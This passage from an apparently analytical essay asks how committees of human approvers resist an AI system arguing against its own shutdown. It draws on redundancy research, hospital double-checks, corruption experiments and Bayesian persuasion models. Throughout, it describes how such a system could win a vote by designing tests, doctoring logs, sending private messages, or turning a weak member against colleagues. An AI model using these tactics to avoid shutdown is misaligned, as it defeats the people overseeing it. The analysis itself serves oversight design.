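Defenders of larger committees can rightly reply that correlation reduces the benefit of extra approvers but removes it only when ρ is 1. In that case the approvers always give way or hold out together, so the risk stays at 30% however many there are. At ρ = 0.5, requiring five people's consent cuts the risk from 30% to 10.6%. A persuader whose argument works on all three approvers 4.1% of the time still has a much harder task than one who faces a single approver, so three approvers may be enough for a company that needs only a modest reduction in risk.

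The gains do shrink quickly. At ρ = 0.5 the second approver lowers the risk by 10.5 percentage points, the third by 4.5 and the fifth by less than 2. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much a correlated group is worth: n members are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, judged by how much their share of votes varies. At ρ = 0.1 a thousand members are worth about ten. At ρ = 0.5 no group, however large, is worth more than two. (This measures how steady the vote is, so it doesn't give the chance of a unanimous mistake.)

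Lowering ρ therefore often makes more sense than adding people. In the beta-binomial model, three approvers at ρ = 0.1 all give way 4.7% of the time, while ten approvers at ρ = 0.5 all give way 6.6% of the time.

The defenders' reply also treats ρ as fixed, but both sides can change it. The company can lower it by giving its approvers different sources, and the system may be able to raise it by getting its own material into all of those sources. When the sources are separate, the remaining ρ depends on how similarly people respond to the same arguments, which no formula can determine.

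## The view that adding people can weaken the decision

People who distrust committees suspect that an approver votes differently when someone else must also consent than she would alone. An engineer who knows that a lawyer will also review the AI system's case may read it less carefully. She may also resist the system and then give in to a colleague it has persuaded. If effects like these are large enough, the company would be safer with one well-chosen approver.

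### Why a group might be easier to move

In the forum argument about the five-inch fence, the third contributor offered a list of ways in which a group could be the easier target. They were theoretical possibilities, and the contributor gave no evidence for them:

- The AI may be better at exploiting relations within a group than at working on a loner.
- Every extra person is another target with weak points of their own, and a more complicated arrangement tends to have more holes.
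- A company that needs one gatekeeper can appoint the most competent person available. Anyone it adds will probably be less competent.
- The AI can convince the weakest member first and go on from there with a human ally.
- That ally can put pressure on colleagues or even attack them, and someone who is strong against a computer may be weak against other people.
- The AI can start an argument among the members and use the distraction.

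Whether adding less competent people weakens the decision depends on how many of them must approve. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of convincing the company's best judge and a 30% chance of convincing each of two others, all independently. If all three must approve, the system succeeds 0.9% of the time, so the weaker colleagues have done no harm. If only two must approve, it succeeds 13.2% of the time, which is worse than letting the best judge decide alone. In most of the cases where it succeeds under this rule, she votes no and the other two outvote her.

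Under a unanimity rule, then, a weak extra member does harm only by changing how the others behave. The best-known argument that this happens comes from research on guarding nuclear sites.

### Sagan on extra guards

After the September 11 attacks, experts told Congress that American nuclear facilities needed more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce, and he described three ways this could happen.

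He called the first common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure. In his example, going from two engines to four on an airliner makes it less likely that every engine stops, but doubles the number that could explode and bring the plane down. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* gives his other example, in which each added bodyguard makes it more likely that one of them is an infiltrator. In both examples the addition itself brings in the danger, whereas the doctored log misled approvers who were already there. Infiltration by guards is a real problem. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

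Whether an extra approver adds risk, as an extra engine can, depends on what she can do alone. If she can only vote, and all three approvers must agree, the system gains little by persuading only her. If the job also gives her the passwords that would let the system out of its restrictions, each appointment adds a person who could release it without a vote.

The second problem is social shirking, which psychologists also call diffusion of responsibility. People put in less effort when they believe that others will do the job. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, and more than 100 reviewers had missed the mistake. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman suspects that they missed it partly because there were so many of them. That is a guess, and they might instead have missed it because they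 all reviewed the same misleading drawings.

Sagan's third problem, overcompensation, happens when people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman compares it to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. A company might likewise give its AI system access to more customers' data because three people must now approve its continued use. The committee would be no easier to persuade, but a wrong decision would do more harm.

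Sagan illustrated shirking with an example in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six has zero effectiveness. The nuclear security researcher Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this result depends heavily on the assumed decline. He recalculated it with each additional guard multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and then by 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

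| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, two guards do better than one. Bunn found the multiplying versions more plausible, because many facilities around the world have large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses beyond a handful of guards. But he said that no public data showed how strong these effects were, and he proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

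Bunn thought that adding guards could also make each one perform better. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might stand and fight in a larger force. A very small force may also have too few people to run a two-person rule. But he added some harms that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that needs guards in a hurry may check their backgrounds less thoroughly, train them for less time or make existing guards work longer hours. Interviews and other sources gave some evidence that this had happened at American nuclear plants after 2001. These are practical versions of the forum contributor's point that the best people are appointed first.

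Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three problems on a computer, switching each on separately. With infiltration, adding guards increased security at first and then reduced it. Shirking alone only wasted effort, although it made the harm from infiltration worse. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either, but it kept the system near a point where infiltrators could do serious damage. Security didn't fall when managers' ability to supervise guards grew along with the force. Since Ghaffarzadegan had to assume the strength of each effect, the simulation helps identify which effects could do harm, but it can't show how often they do.

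A committee's break-even point is easier to calculate. Assume again that the system has a 30% chance of convincing an approver who works alone, and that all three members must agree. If their errors are independent, shirking would have to raise the system's chance of convincing each member above 67% before the committee did worse than one careful person. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5 in the beta-binomial model, that threshold falls to about 49%. At ρ = 1, any shirking makes the committee worse than one person. Shirking is therefore most dangerous in committees whose members already share their sources, because they have little protection to lose.

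The short paper *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a mathematical model in which a larger team can end up less reliable than a smaller one. Monitoring takes effort, and each new member leads the others to put in less. The result depends on how quickly effort falls, which only measurement can determine.

### Persuading a group through one of its members

In *Consensus Building* (2007), the economists Caillaud and Tirole studied a persuader who needs a committee's approval for a project and plans the order in which to approach its members. They call this persuader the sponsor. Each member will either gain or lose from the project, and nobody knows which at the start. A member can find out for certain by studying the sponsor's detailed report, but that takes time and effort.

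Her first guess at her chance of gaining, p, determines what she does. Call her possible gain G, her possible loss L and the cost of studying the report c:

- Without a report, she approves if p is at least L/(G + L).
- If she has the report, she studies it when p lies between c/G and 1 − c/L.
- Below c/G she refuses without reading, because the project is too unlikely to suit her.
- Above 1 − c/L she approves without reading. Caillaud and Tirole call her a champion.

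With a gain or loss of 10 and a cost of 2, she studies the report if her first guess is between 20% and 80%. If she doesn't read it, she approves the proposal when that guess is 50% or more.

Suppose an engineer puts her chance of gaining from a project at 30%, a lawyer puts his at 18%, and any project good for the lawyer is also good for the engineer. Deciding alone, the lawyer would refuse without reading the report, while the engineer would read it and approve 30% of the time.

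When both must consent, the sponsor gives the report to the engineer and asks the lawyer to vote without reading it. If the engineer approves, the lawyer can infer that she stands to gain, which raises his own chance of gaining from 18% to 60% (18 divided by 30). Because that is above 50%, he approves the project too. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. Adding the engineer to a committee of one lawyer has raised the sponsor's chance of approval from zero to 30%, even though the project now needs two votes.

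The same thing can happen when a company picks approvers at random. If half the candidates are like the engineer and half are like the lawyer, a single approver says yes 15% of the time. Two approvers both say yes 22.5% of the time, provided that either type will follow an engineer who has read the report. The rate is higher because a second approver makes the sponsor more likely to find someone willing to listen.

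The cascade requires three conditions. First, members' interests must be correlated, so that one member's approval is good news for the other. If their interests are independent, the sponsor has to convince each member separately, and if they conflict, one member's approval makes the other less inclined to approve, which may have helped Arepo's panel of gatekeepers with opposed convictions. Second, the first member must be undecided enough to study the report. An engineer who was 90% sure beforehand would approve the project without reading it, so the lawyer would learn nothing from her approval. In the model, the sponsor can therefore lose the vote because a supporter is too strong. Third, the sponsor can choose who sees the evidence but cannot forge it, so a member who studies the report learns the truth about her own interests.

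In a larger committee whose members' interests are ranked in this way, one member's study can be enough to win approval, however many votes the rule requires. The sponsor's best choice is the most favorable member whose approval would still convince the pivotal approver, whose vote completes the quorum. That member need not be the pivotal approver or the strongest opponent. On the committee judging the AI system, three signatures may therefore rest on a single member's study.

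But approving more often doesn't mean deciding badly. The engineer studied the report, and the lawyer has good reason to follow her. Together they also approve no more often than the engineer would alone. The example therefore shows that a pair can be easier to persuade than a badly chosen single approver, which is a weaker claim than the critics want to make.

Another of Caillaud and Tirole's results comes closer to supporting this view. The two members are alike. Each initially sees a 40% chance of gaining from the project, which rises to 70% on learning that the other would gain. Either one deciding alone would read the report and approve 40% of the time. The sponsor commits to a random draw and keeps the result secret. There is a 5 in 14 chance that it asks only the engineer to read the report, a 5 in 14 chance that it asks only the lawyer, and a 4 in 14 chance that it asks neither. A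 member who receives no report can't tell whether the other has one, but thinks it likely enough to make approval just worthwhile. The project then passes 57% of the time, and in half of those approvals neither member has read the report.

This pair is easier to persuade than either member alone, even though both reason correctly and the sponsor has not lied about the project. The arrangement depends on private messages. Caillaud and Tirole point out that it fails if the members talk before voting, because they would discover that neither had read the report. A committee could get the same protection by logging who has opened which records. Talking helps less against the ordinary cascade, because the engineer in that case has read the report.

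An AI system that writes its own report isn't held to the third condition. If the report is false, the engineer may study it carefully and still be wrongly convinced, and the lawyer will then trust her conclusion because she checked. She may also repeat the argument to him in terms that suit him better than the system's would have. This can happen without the wish for agreement that Irving Janis called groupthink, because it is enough that the members respect each other's judgment.

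### Double-checking drugs in hospitals

Hospitals offer better measurements of what a second person adds than nuclear sites do. Many require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. If the second nurse made no difference, the check would only waste time. Evidence that adding people weakens a decision would have to show two nurses making more errors than one.

How they check matters. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose and identifies the patient herself, without knowing her colleague's answer. In a primed check, she confirms an answer she has already been given, as when a colleague holds up a syringe and asks whether five milliliters looks right. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, reports that routine checks range from independent to primed, so a completed form doesn't prove that anyone checked independently. It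 also found that nurses often skip or weaken the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the risk is low.

An older comparison gives weak support for adding a second nurse. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* gives its figures as 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. That is a 29% fall, which the researchers who made the comparison doubted was large enough to matter clinically. If the first nurse was as careful as she would have been alone, the second caught about three in ten of the errors that would have reached a patient. The second nurse may instead have caught more while the first became careless. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but even if the first nurse was less careful, the second check more than made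 up for it.

A hospital in the Australian state of Victoria let one registered nurse check medications that had previously required two, including insulin, blood products and cancer drugs. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that staff recorded four administration errors in seven months of single checks, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to rule out a considerable benefit or harm. They also come from incident reports, which miss any error that nobody noticed.

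*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the reviewed studies didn't define independent double-checking or measure whether nurses did it, so the finding may apply more to primed checks than to independent ones. The intensive-care paper itself, however, attributes a 30% lower risk of missed doses to double-checking.

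Some surveys also favor checking, though they are hard to interpret. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* found that anesthetists at eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals who didn't always double-check their drugs were about 3.5 times as likely to report errors as those who did. But some who double-checked may have been rechecking their own work rather than having a second person check it. The paper also cites a randomized trial from the United States in which double-checked drugs were less likely to involve an error.

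*Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units where a second nurse checked every drug. Units with no second check had 1.65 times the odds, but that estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference. Partial checking might be worse than none because it makes staff careless about the unchecked drugs. It seems at least as likely that units which had already suffered errors introduced checks for their most dangerous drugs, or that units with partial checks were more willing to report mistakes. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

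None of this research clearly shows that a second nurse causes harm, and some of it shows a modest benefit. The hospital findings also concern honest mistakes that can be checked against a label. A committee that hears the AI system's conclusion from a colleague before it looks at the evidence is doing a primed check, and its question is much harder than whether a dose is correct.

### Two officials and one briber

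Many governments and companies guard against corruption with a two-person rule, often called the four-eyes principle. In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, the economist Lambsdorff discusses measures that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive, and he includes the rule among six examples of anti-corruption practice.

Researchers can use a corruption game in the laboratory to test whether adding people weakens a decision. One participant plays a briber and may offer money to another, who plays an official. An official who takes the money can return a favor that harms other people. Under the four-eyes principle, two officials decide together. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that introducing the principle in such a game increased corrupt behavior. This is the clearest measured case of an additional approver doing harm.

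Schikora also recorded the messages that the officials sent each other while deciding. Arguments for making more money crowded out arguments about the people who would suffer. A lone official has to justify accepting to herself, but two officials can give each other reasons to accept, and each can think of the other as sharing the blame.

In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether talking is the cause. One potential briber faced two potential bribe-takers, who could communicate in some groups and not in others. Horten reports no significant effect of communication on the bribe-takers. This is weak evidence against Schikora's explanation, because it comes from a student's seminar paper and the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

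Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, instead required two people to act together to offer a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The result favors the four-eyes principle, but it bears only indirectly on approvers because it concerns the people offering the bribe. It also suggests that the effect of a second person can change with experience, which a single round wouldn't reveal.

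Schikora's participants also knew who would lose, as bribed officials do, and the profit gave them a reason to agree with each other. An approver who believes a false safety report isn't knowingly colluding with her colleagues. The experiment is more relevant when the AI system's offer appeals to the members' interests, for example by reminding a manager that an outage would cost her department its annual bonus. A company choosing approvers could therefore ask each candidate what they would personally lose if the system were shut down, and avoid appointing two people who would lose the same thing.

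## The view that the voting rule and the strictest member decide

The voting rule sets how many votes the system needs, which affects how much harm a member with a personal stake can do. Some economists who study persuasion think this rule matters more than the number of approvers. Under the safest rules in their models, the member who is hardest to convince decides.

### Whom the persuader must win

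Suppose a system has an independent 30% chance of convincing each member of the committee of three that it should keep running. If any one member can shut it down, the system must convince all three, which happens 2.7% of the time. If a shutdown needs two votes, it must convince at least two members, which happens 21.6% of the time. If a shutdown needs all three votes, it must convince at least one, which happens 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7³). In general, if m of the n approvers must agree to a shutdown, the system has to convince at least n − m + 1 of them.

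The last column of the table shows the same calculation with errors correlated at ρ = 0.5, using the beta-binomial model from the discussion of shared causes.

| Votes needed for a shutdown | Members the system must convince | Success, independent errors | Success, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| Two | Two | 21.6% | 28.6% |
| Three | One | 65.7% | 46.5% |

Correlation helps a system that must convince all three members, but it hurts one that needs only a single ally, because the members also refuse together more often. When the system needs two of the three, the effect depends on how persuasive it is. If its chance of convincing each member is 60% rather than 30%, a correlation of ρ = 0.5 lowers its chance of convincing at least two from 64.8% to 60.8%.

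Adding people helps only if the default outcome favors them. When a shutdown must be unanimous, going from three independent members to five raises the system's chance of avoiding it from 65.7% to 83.2%, because the system needs only one ally and has more people to try.

### A persuader that chooses the evidence

So far the 30% has been a fixed number. A persuader that controls the evidence can adjust how convincing it is, and how convincing it must be depends on whose consent the persuader needs. Economists study this with a model called Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule for updating a belief on new evidence. In the model, a sender decides what evidence somebody will produce, and the receivers know how it was produced and draw the correct conclusion from it.

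In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, but he must by law report everything he finds.

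Without an investigation the judge acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty and half innocent. The judge knows this, so when a defendant is incriminated she sees an even chance of guilt and convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty, and she makes no mistake in reasoning.

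Now suppose that the AI system can choose the safety test, and that the three committee members initially think there is a 30% chance it is safe. One member will let it run if she is at least 50% confident that it is safe, another requires 60% and the third 80%. They all know how the test works and see its true result. The system gains nothing from a test that fails a safe system, so it only has to choose how often an unsafe one passes. It raises that rate until the member whose vote it needs is just willing to approve. If she requires confidence t, an unsafe system can pass with probability (0.3/0.7) × (1 − t)/t.

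| Consents needed to keep running | Member the test must satisfy | Safe system runs | Unsafe system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The one who demands 50% | 100% | 42.9% |
| Two | The one who demands 60% | 100% | 28.6% |
| Three | The one who demands 80% | 100% | 10.7% |

The formula does not include the number of members, so one member who demands 80% confidence, deciding alone, would also let an unsafe system run 10.7% of the time. Adding ninety-nine colleagues with lower standards and requiring everyone's consent would not change that rate. This contradicts the earlier multiplication of 30% by itself because the members here never misread the evidence. They differ only in how much evidence they require, so a lenient colleague would never reject a system that the strictest member approved.

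The strict rule reduces the system's chance of approval, so the system offers a better test. Every member can gain from that, including the lenient ones. When the consent of the member who demands 50% confidence is enough, the test leaves her exactly indifferent about approving, so she gains nothing from it. When the system also needs her strictest colleague's consent, she benefits from a test that catches nearly nine in ten unsafe systems.

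### Majorities that vote against their own interests

When the only possibilities are safe and unsafe, the members disagree only about how sure they need to be. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) allows for more kinds of disagreement. In its model, a politician designs a public test of a policy, and the policy passes if at least k voters approve it.

In their simplest example, a proposal will benefit one of three voters by 1.1 and cost each of the others 1, and nobody knows who the winner is. Each voter expects to lose 0.3, so without evidence all three refuse. If they learned the whole truth, the two losers would outvote the winner. The politician instead arranges a test that publicly identifies one loser and reveals nothing about the other two. Each of those two now has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 0.05, so both approve. The proposal always passes by two votes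 to one, and all three voters are worse off on average than they would have been without the test. If the proposal needed all three votes, no test could get it through, because each voter would need to be at least 48% confident that she was the winner.

These voters would disagree even if they knew all the facts. Alonso and Câmara also show that a majority can lose when everyone who knew the facts would agree on the right decision. Suppose the AI system has a 20% chance of being safe, a 40% chance of having a minor fault and a 40% chance of having a serious fault. All three members would keep a safe system and shut down a faulty one, but they differ in how much each fault matters. The numbers below, invented to illustrate the result, are each member's gain or loss from letting the system run, compared with a shutdown.

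| Member | Safe | Minor fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | +1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| Lawyer | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Manager | +1 | −0.25 | −4 |

If the system needs two votes, its best plan is to issue one of three public reports. The first rules out a serious fault but leaves an 80% chance of a minor one. The manager, who mainly fears a serious fault, is barely willing to accept those odds, and the lawyer also agrees. The second gives a 56% chance that the system is safe and a 44% chance of a serious fault. The engineer, who minds both faults about equally, is barely willing to accept those odds, and the lawyer agrees again. The third shows a serious fault, and everybody refuses.

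The system then runs 68% of the time, including every time it has a minor fault and one in five times it has a serious fault. On average the engineer loses 0.30 and the manager loses 0.22, though each votes only for what looks acceptable to her. Each loses because the other and the lawyer sometimes outvote her.

If the system needs all three votes, a single report has to satisfy everyone. Its best test passes all safe systems, half of those with a minor fault, and none with a serious fault. The system then runs 40% of the time. The engineer now breaks even and the manager gains 0.15. Even the lawyer, who is the easiest to persuade, gains 0.18 instead of 0.14.

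Alonso and Câmara prove several general results along these lines:

- If the proposal needs everyone's consent, the politician's test leaves nobody worse off on average than having no test, because each voter can refuse.
- If it needs only k votes and k is less than the whole group, at most k − 1 voters come out strictly ahead.
- If the voters rank the possibilities from best to worst in the same order and would agree once they knew the truth, every voter does at least as well each time the rule demands one more consent, so all of them prefer unanimity.

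The last result holds only under certain conditions. If members would still disagree after learning all the facts, unanimity can block proposals that most of them rightly want. Alonso and Câmara describe this as a trade-off between control and information, since a stricter rule makes the politician provide better evidence but may also lead members to reject too many proposals.

Alonso and Câmara doubt that a committee could keep majority voting and hold itself to approving nothing without a thorough test. Once a fairly good but imperfect test had convinced a majority, that majority would want to go ahead, and the minority would find it hard to prove in court that the test fell short. A voting rule is easier to write into a contract than a testing standard.

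They also find that a politician can do as well through an intermediary as through a test. She privately shows the truth to a well-chosen endorser, who then advises the voters. The best endorser is less biased than she is but more biased than the voters. An AI system that can pick which outside expert to brief may be in a similar position.

### Public and private messages

In Alonso and Câmara's model, the politician shows everyone the same evidence. Bardhi and Guo's *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (2018) lets the sender give each voter a private message, and finds that this gains the sender nothing if the proposal needs everyone's consent. A voter who receives a favorable message knows that her vote matters only if all the others approve too, so she can decide as though they had all received favorable messages, which is what a public announcement would have told her. For the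 same reason, the order in which the sender approaches the voters makes no difference.

Bardhi and Guo also find that more voters can only hurt the sender when everyone must consent. Caillaud and Tirole's sponsor could gain from a second member, but only because reading the report took effort and a single reluctant member might not read it. Bardhi and Guo's voters get their information without effort.

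In Bardhi and Guo's model, if approval doesn't require every member's consent, the sender can use private messages to win approval almost every time, whether the project is good or bad. Suppose the AI system needs two votes out of three. It privately advises all three members to approve about 99% of the time, whether or not the project is safe. It advises exactly two members to approve 1% of the time when the project is safe and 0.01% of the time when it is unsafe. Occasionally it advises only one member to approve, mostly when the project is unsafe.

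A member who is advised to approve then considers when her vote would change the outcome. If all three members got that advice, the other two will approve the system without her. Her vote matters only if exactly one colleague got the same advice, and in that case the system is 98% likely to be safe. So she approves, as do the others, and they approve an unsafe system 99% of the time.

Real people are unlikely to behave this way. The member is advised to approve so often that she learns almost nothing from the advice, and she still thinks there is only a 30% chance that the system is safe. Few engineers would sign on that basis, however well they reasoned about pivotal votes.

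A milder version, in which each member goes by her own message, seems more realistic. When the system is unsafe, it sends a false all-clear to different pairs of members on different occasions. If two consents are enough, it can convince the members who demand 50% and 60% on 28.6% of the occasions when it is unsafe, and those who demand 50% and 80% on a further 10.7%. Neither the 60% member nor the 80% member sees more false all-clears than she would tolerate.

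| Consents needed | Public messages | Private, each goes by her own message | Private, each considers when her vote is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 42.9% | 82.1% | almost 100% |
| Two | 28.6% | 39.3% | almost 100% |
| Three | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

The table gives the chance that an unsafe system runs. That chance is the same for every kind of message only in the last row, so a company that can't monitor private conversations has an extra reason to require everyone's consent. The company could also make the messages public by having the members pool them, if the members report them honestly.

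The advantage of private messages depends on the members' interests. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) describes a seven-voter election that the sender's candidate always wins with private messages and never wins with public ones. Six of the voters form three pairs, and each pair favors the candidate in a different one of three equally likely situations. The seventh always votes for him, and he needs four votes. Members of a pair vote for him only if they are at least two-thirds sure that their situation is the real one. A public message can make at most one pair that confident, so the candidate gets at most three votes. Private messages can give voters different beliefs, even within a pair, so the sender can always win over the pair that really does favor the candidate and one misled voter from another pair.

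Good public messages can also be harder to find than private ones. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, prove that a computer can find the best private messages efficiently. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method for public messages comes within any fixed factor of the best result. Their later paper, *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), reaches a similar conclusion even for a sender who accepts messages that are only roughly optimal and roughly persuasive. This gives a small committee little protection, because the difficulty grows with the number of voters and possible situations, and the three-member examples above can be solved with pencil and paper.

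Specialization also limits the persuader. An engineer might see evidence only about the software and a lawyer only about the contracts, with neither message depending on the facts in the other's field. Bardhi and Guo find that the persuader then can't be certain of approval, even when it needs fewer than all the votes. When it needs every vote, it gives the strictest members the most accurate information, sometimes the complete truth about their own field, because their approval reassures the rest. The most lenient members approve without learning anything directly, and here too the quality of the decision depends mostly on the strictest members.

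### Rule by the most demanding member

All these voters depend entirely on what the persuader gives them. Real approvers can also investigate for themselves, though this takes time. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) adds this possibility and compares every voting rule the committee could use. A lobbyist who always wants a policy to go ahead first produces public evidence for free. Each member can then spend time or effort investigating privately before the vote. All members want good policies to pass and bad ones to fail, but they differ in how cautious they are and in how much time or effort an investigation takes them.

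Akkar proves that no rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. Compared with any other rule, this rule is at least as likely to enact a good policy and at least as likely to block a bad one, and no member spends more time investigating.

The most demanding member is the one who needs the most confidence to approve without investigating. That level can be higher than the confidence she would need if she couldn't investigate. Suppose the strictest of the three members would approve at 80% if she had to decide immediately, but would rather check for herself unless she was at least 90% sure. The lobbyist doesn't want her to check, because she might find something that leads her to reject the system, so he supplies a test that makes her exactly 90% sure when the system passes. Her ability to investigate improves the evidence even though she never uses it, because an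 unsafe system now passes 4.8% of the time instead of 10.7%.

In the proof, the most demanding member never blocks a good policy when she decides alone, because she refuses only if the lobbyist's evidence proves the policy bad. Nobody spends anything on investigating either. Another rule could therefore do better only by approving bad policies less often, which means approving less often overall.

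Akkar then shows that no other rule approves less often. Under any rule, the lobbyist can produce the same evidence he would have produced for the most demanding member if she decided alone. When that evidence is favorable, she and all the other members are confident enough to approve without checking. Sharing the decision also gives each member less reason to check than she would have alone, because the others' votes may make her findings irrelevant. The members therefore all approve at least as often as the most demanding one would have alone.

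This last step depends on what the members expect of each other. A member who believes that the others will not investigate has no reason to investigate herself. But if she expects them to investigate, she may want her own information to decide whether to support a colleague who has found a problem. The same committee can therefore settle into either habit. Akkar assumes the outcome that the lobbyist likes best, in which nobody checks. He acknowledges that committees whose members do check may exist, but leaves them for future research. A company with a culture of checking might do better with several approvers than the theorem suggests.

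The theorem also assumes that members understand the evidence correctly. If the strictest member might fall for a false claim, a second person who must also consent may catch it, as in the arithmetic for independent errors. Requiring everyone's consent keeps the strictest member's veto and adds this protection. Under this rule, the company also doesn't need to know in advance who its strictest member is, which may differ from one question to the next.

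### When the persuader does not have to be honest

In all these models the persuader chooses which evidence to produce but cannot falsify it. Kamenica (2019) says this gives the persuader more commitment power than other theories of communication do. He also notes that the outcome is the same if the persuader publicly chooses how much it will learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. Either way, something outside the persuader has to guarantee that what the receivers see is true, and that guarantee is missing when the persuader is an AI system that can edit its own logs.

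*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a case in between. A leader wants a firm to invest, and the firm relies on a central bank report. Sometimes the report follows the official procedure and sometimes the leader dictates it, and the firm can't tell which. Suppose the system can likewise write our committee's test result 20% of the time, without the members being able to tell when. If the members know this can happen, a pass can't make them more than 68% confident that the system is safe, however rigorous the official test is. The member who demands 80% will always refuse, so under a unanimity rule the committee shuts down every system, including the safe ones. If they don't know, the strictest member's veto fails, and an unsafe system runs 28.6% of the time instead of 10.7%.

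The strictest member can still decide the outcome even if the persuader may lie about its test result. In Li and Xu (2024), *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, a proposer runs a test, sees the result privately and can report whatever it likes before proposing a project. Only a pass-or-fail test remains credible, because if several results would lead to a proposal, the proposer would always report the most persuasive one and the others would stop believing it. When several people must consent, the proposer has to persuade only the one least likely to accept.

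But Li and Xu's proposer would itself lose from some projects, so its decision to propose one is informative. An AI system that always argued for its own continuation would propose to keep running whatever the test had found, so its report would carry no information. Members who understood that would ignore the report and rely on other evidence.

People also do not reason as the model requires. It assumes that receivers know the chance of each possibility in advance, understand exactly how often a test misleads, and update correctly. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Bayesian persuasion*, which applies the model to persuasive AI, expected that in most cases nobody could even define the set of possible states of the world. People who reason differently are not always easier to persuade. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who is strongly loss-averse, meaning that she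 weighs losses more heavily than equal gains, and finds that the prosecutor persuades her less effectively.

The persuader must also know how much confidence each member demands. If it wrongly thinks that the strictest member requires only 75% and designs its test accordingly, she refuses every time. If it aims for 85% to be safe, an unsafe system passes only 7.6% of the time. A company might therefore benefit from keeping its members' standards private, though a persuader that talked to them for long enough could probably estimate them.

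### What unanimity can cost

Economists have another objection to unanimity, which applies even without a persuader. *Convicting the Innocent*, a 1998 paper by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argues that unanimous verdicts can be worse than majority verdicts when jurors vote strategically. Akkar counts it among the seminal works on voting. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else has also voted to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may conclude that so many others can't be wrong, and vote to convict against her own evidence. If every juror reasons this way, the vote no longer combines what they know.

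Suppose all three committee members must consent before a system runs, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each member does a private check that is right 70% of the time and wants to approve if the system is at least as likely to be safe as not. If they all voted according to their own checks, an unsafe system would run 2.7% of the time. But a member whose check has found a problem knows that her vote matters only if the other two approve. If those two voted by their checks, their two good results and her one bad one would make the system 70% likely to be safe, so she would rather approve. The members' behavior is stable only when each one who has found a problem still approves 31% of the time, and an unsafe system then runs 14.1% of the time.

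Larger committees do worse under a unanimity rule. With eleven members, a member who has found a problem votes to approve anyway 81% of the time, and an unsafe system runs 20.5% of the time. If each member voted according to her own check and a simple majority decided, an unsafe system would run only 7.8% of the time. The majority would also wrongly stop a safe system 7.8% of the time, compared with 48% under unanimity.

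For three members, unanimity still lets fewer unsafe systems run than majority voting does (14.1% versus 21.6%). The calculation also assumes that members can't tell each other what they found, and that they reason carefully about when their vote would decide the outcome, which most people probably don't. The simplest remedy may be to ask members to record what their own check found before they consider what others will do.

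Akkar mentions another drawback of strict rules, which Nicola Persico identified in 2004. Members have less incentive to gather information when a decision needs a large majority, so such rules are often not the best. Persico's advice is nearly the opposite of Alonso and Câmara's because his committee has no outside party to inform it, while theirs has no members who can investigate. The AI committee is somewhere in between, since its members can investigate but depend on the system for much of what they would look at.

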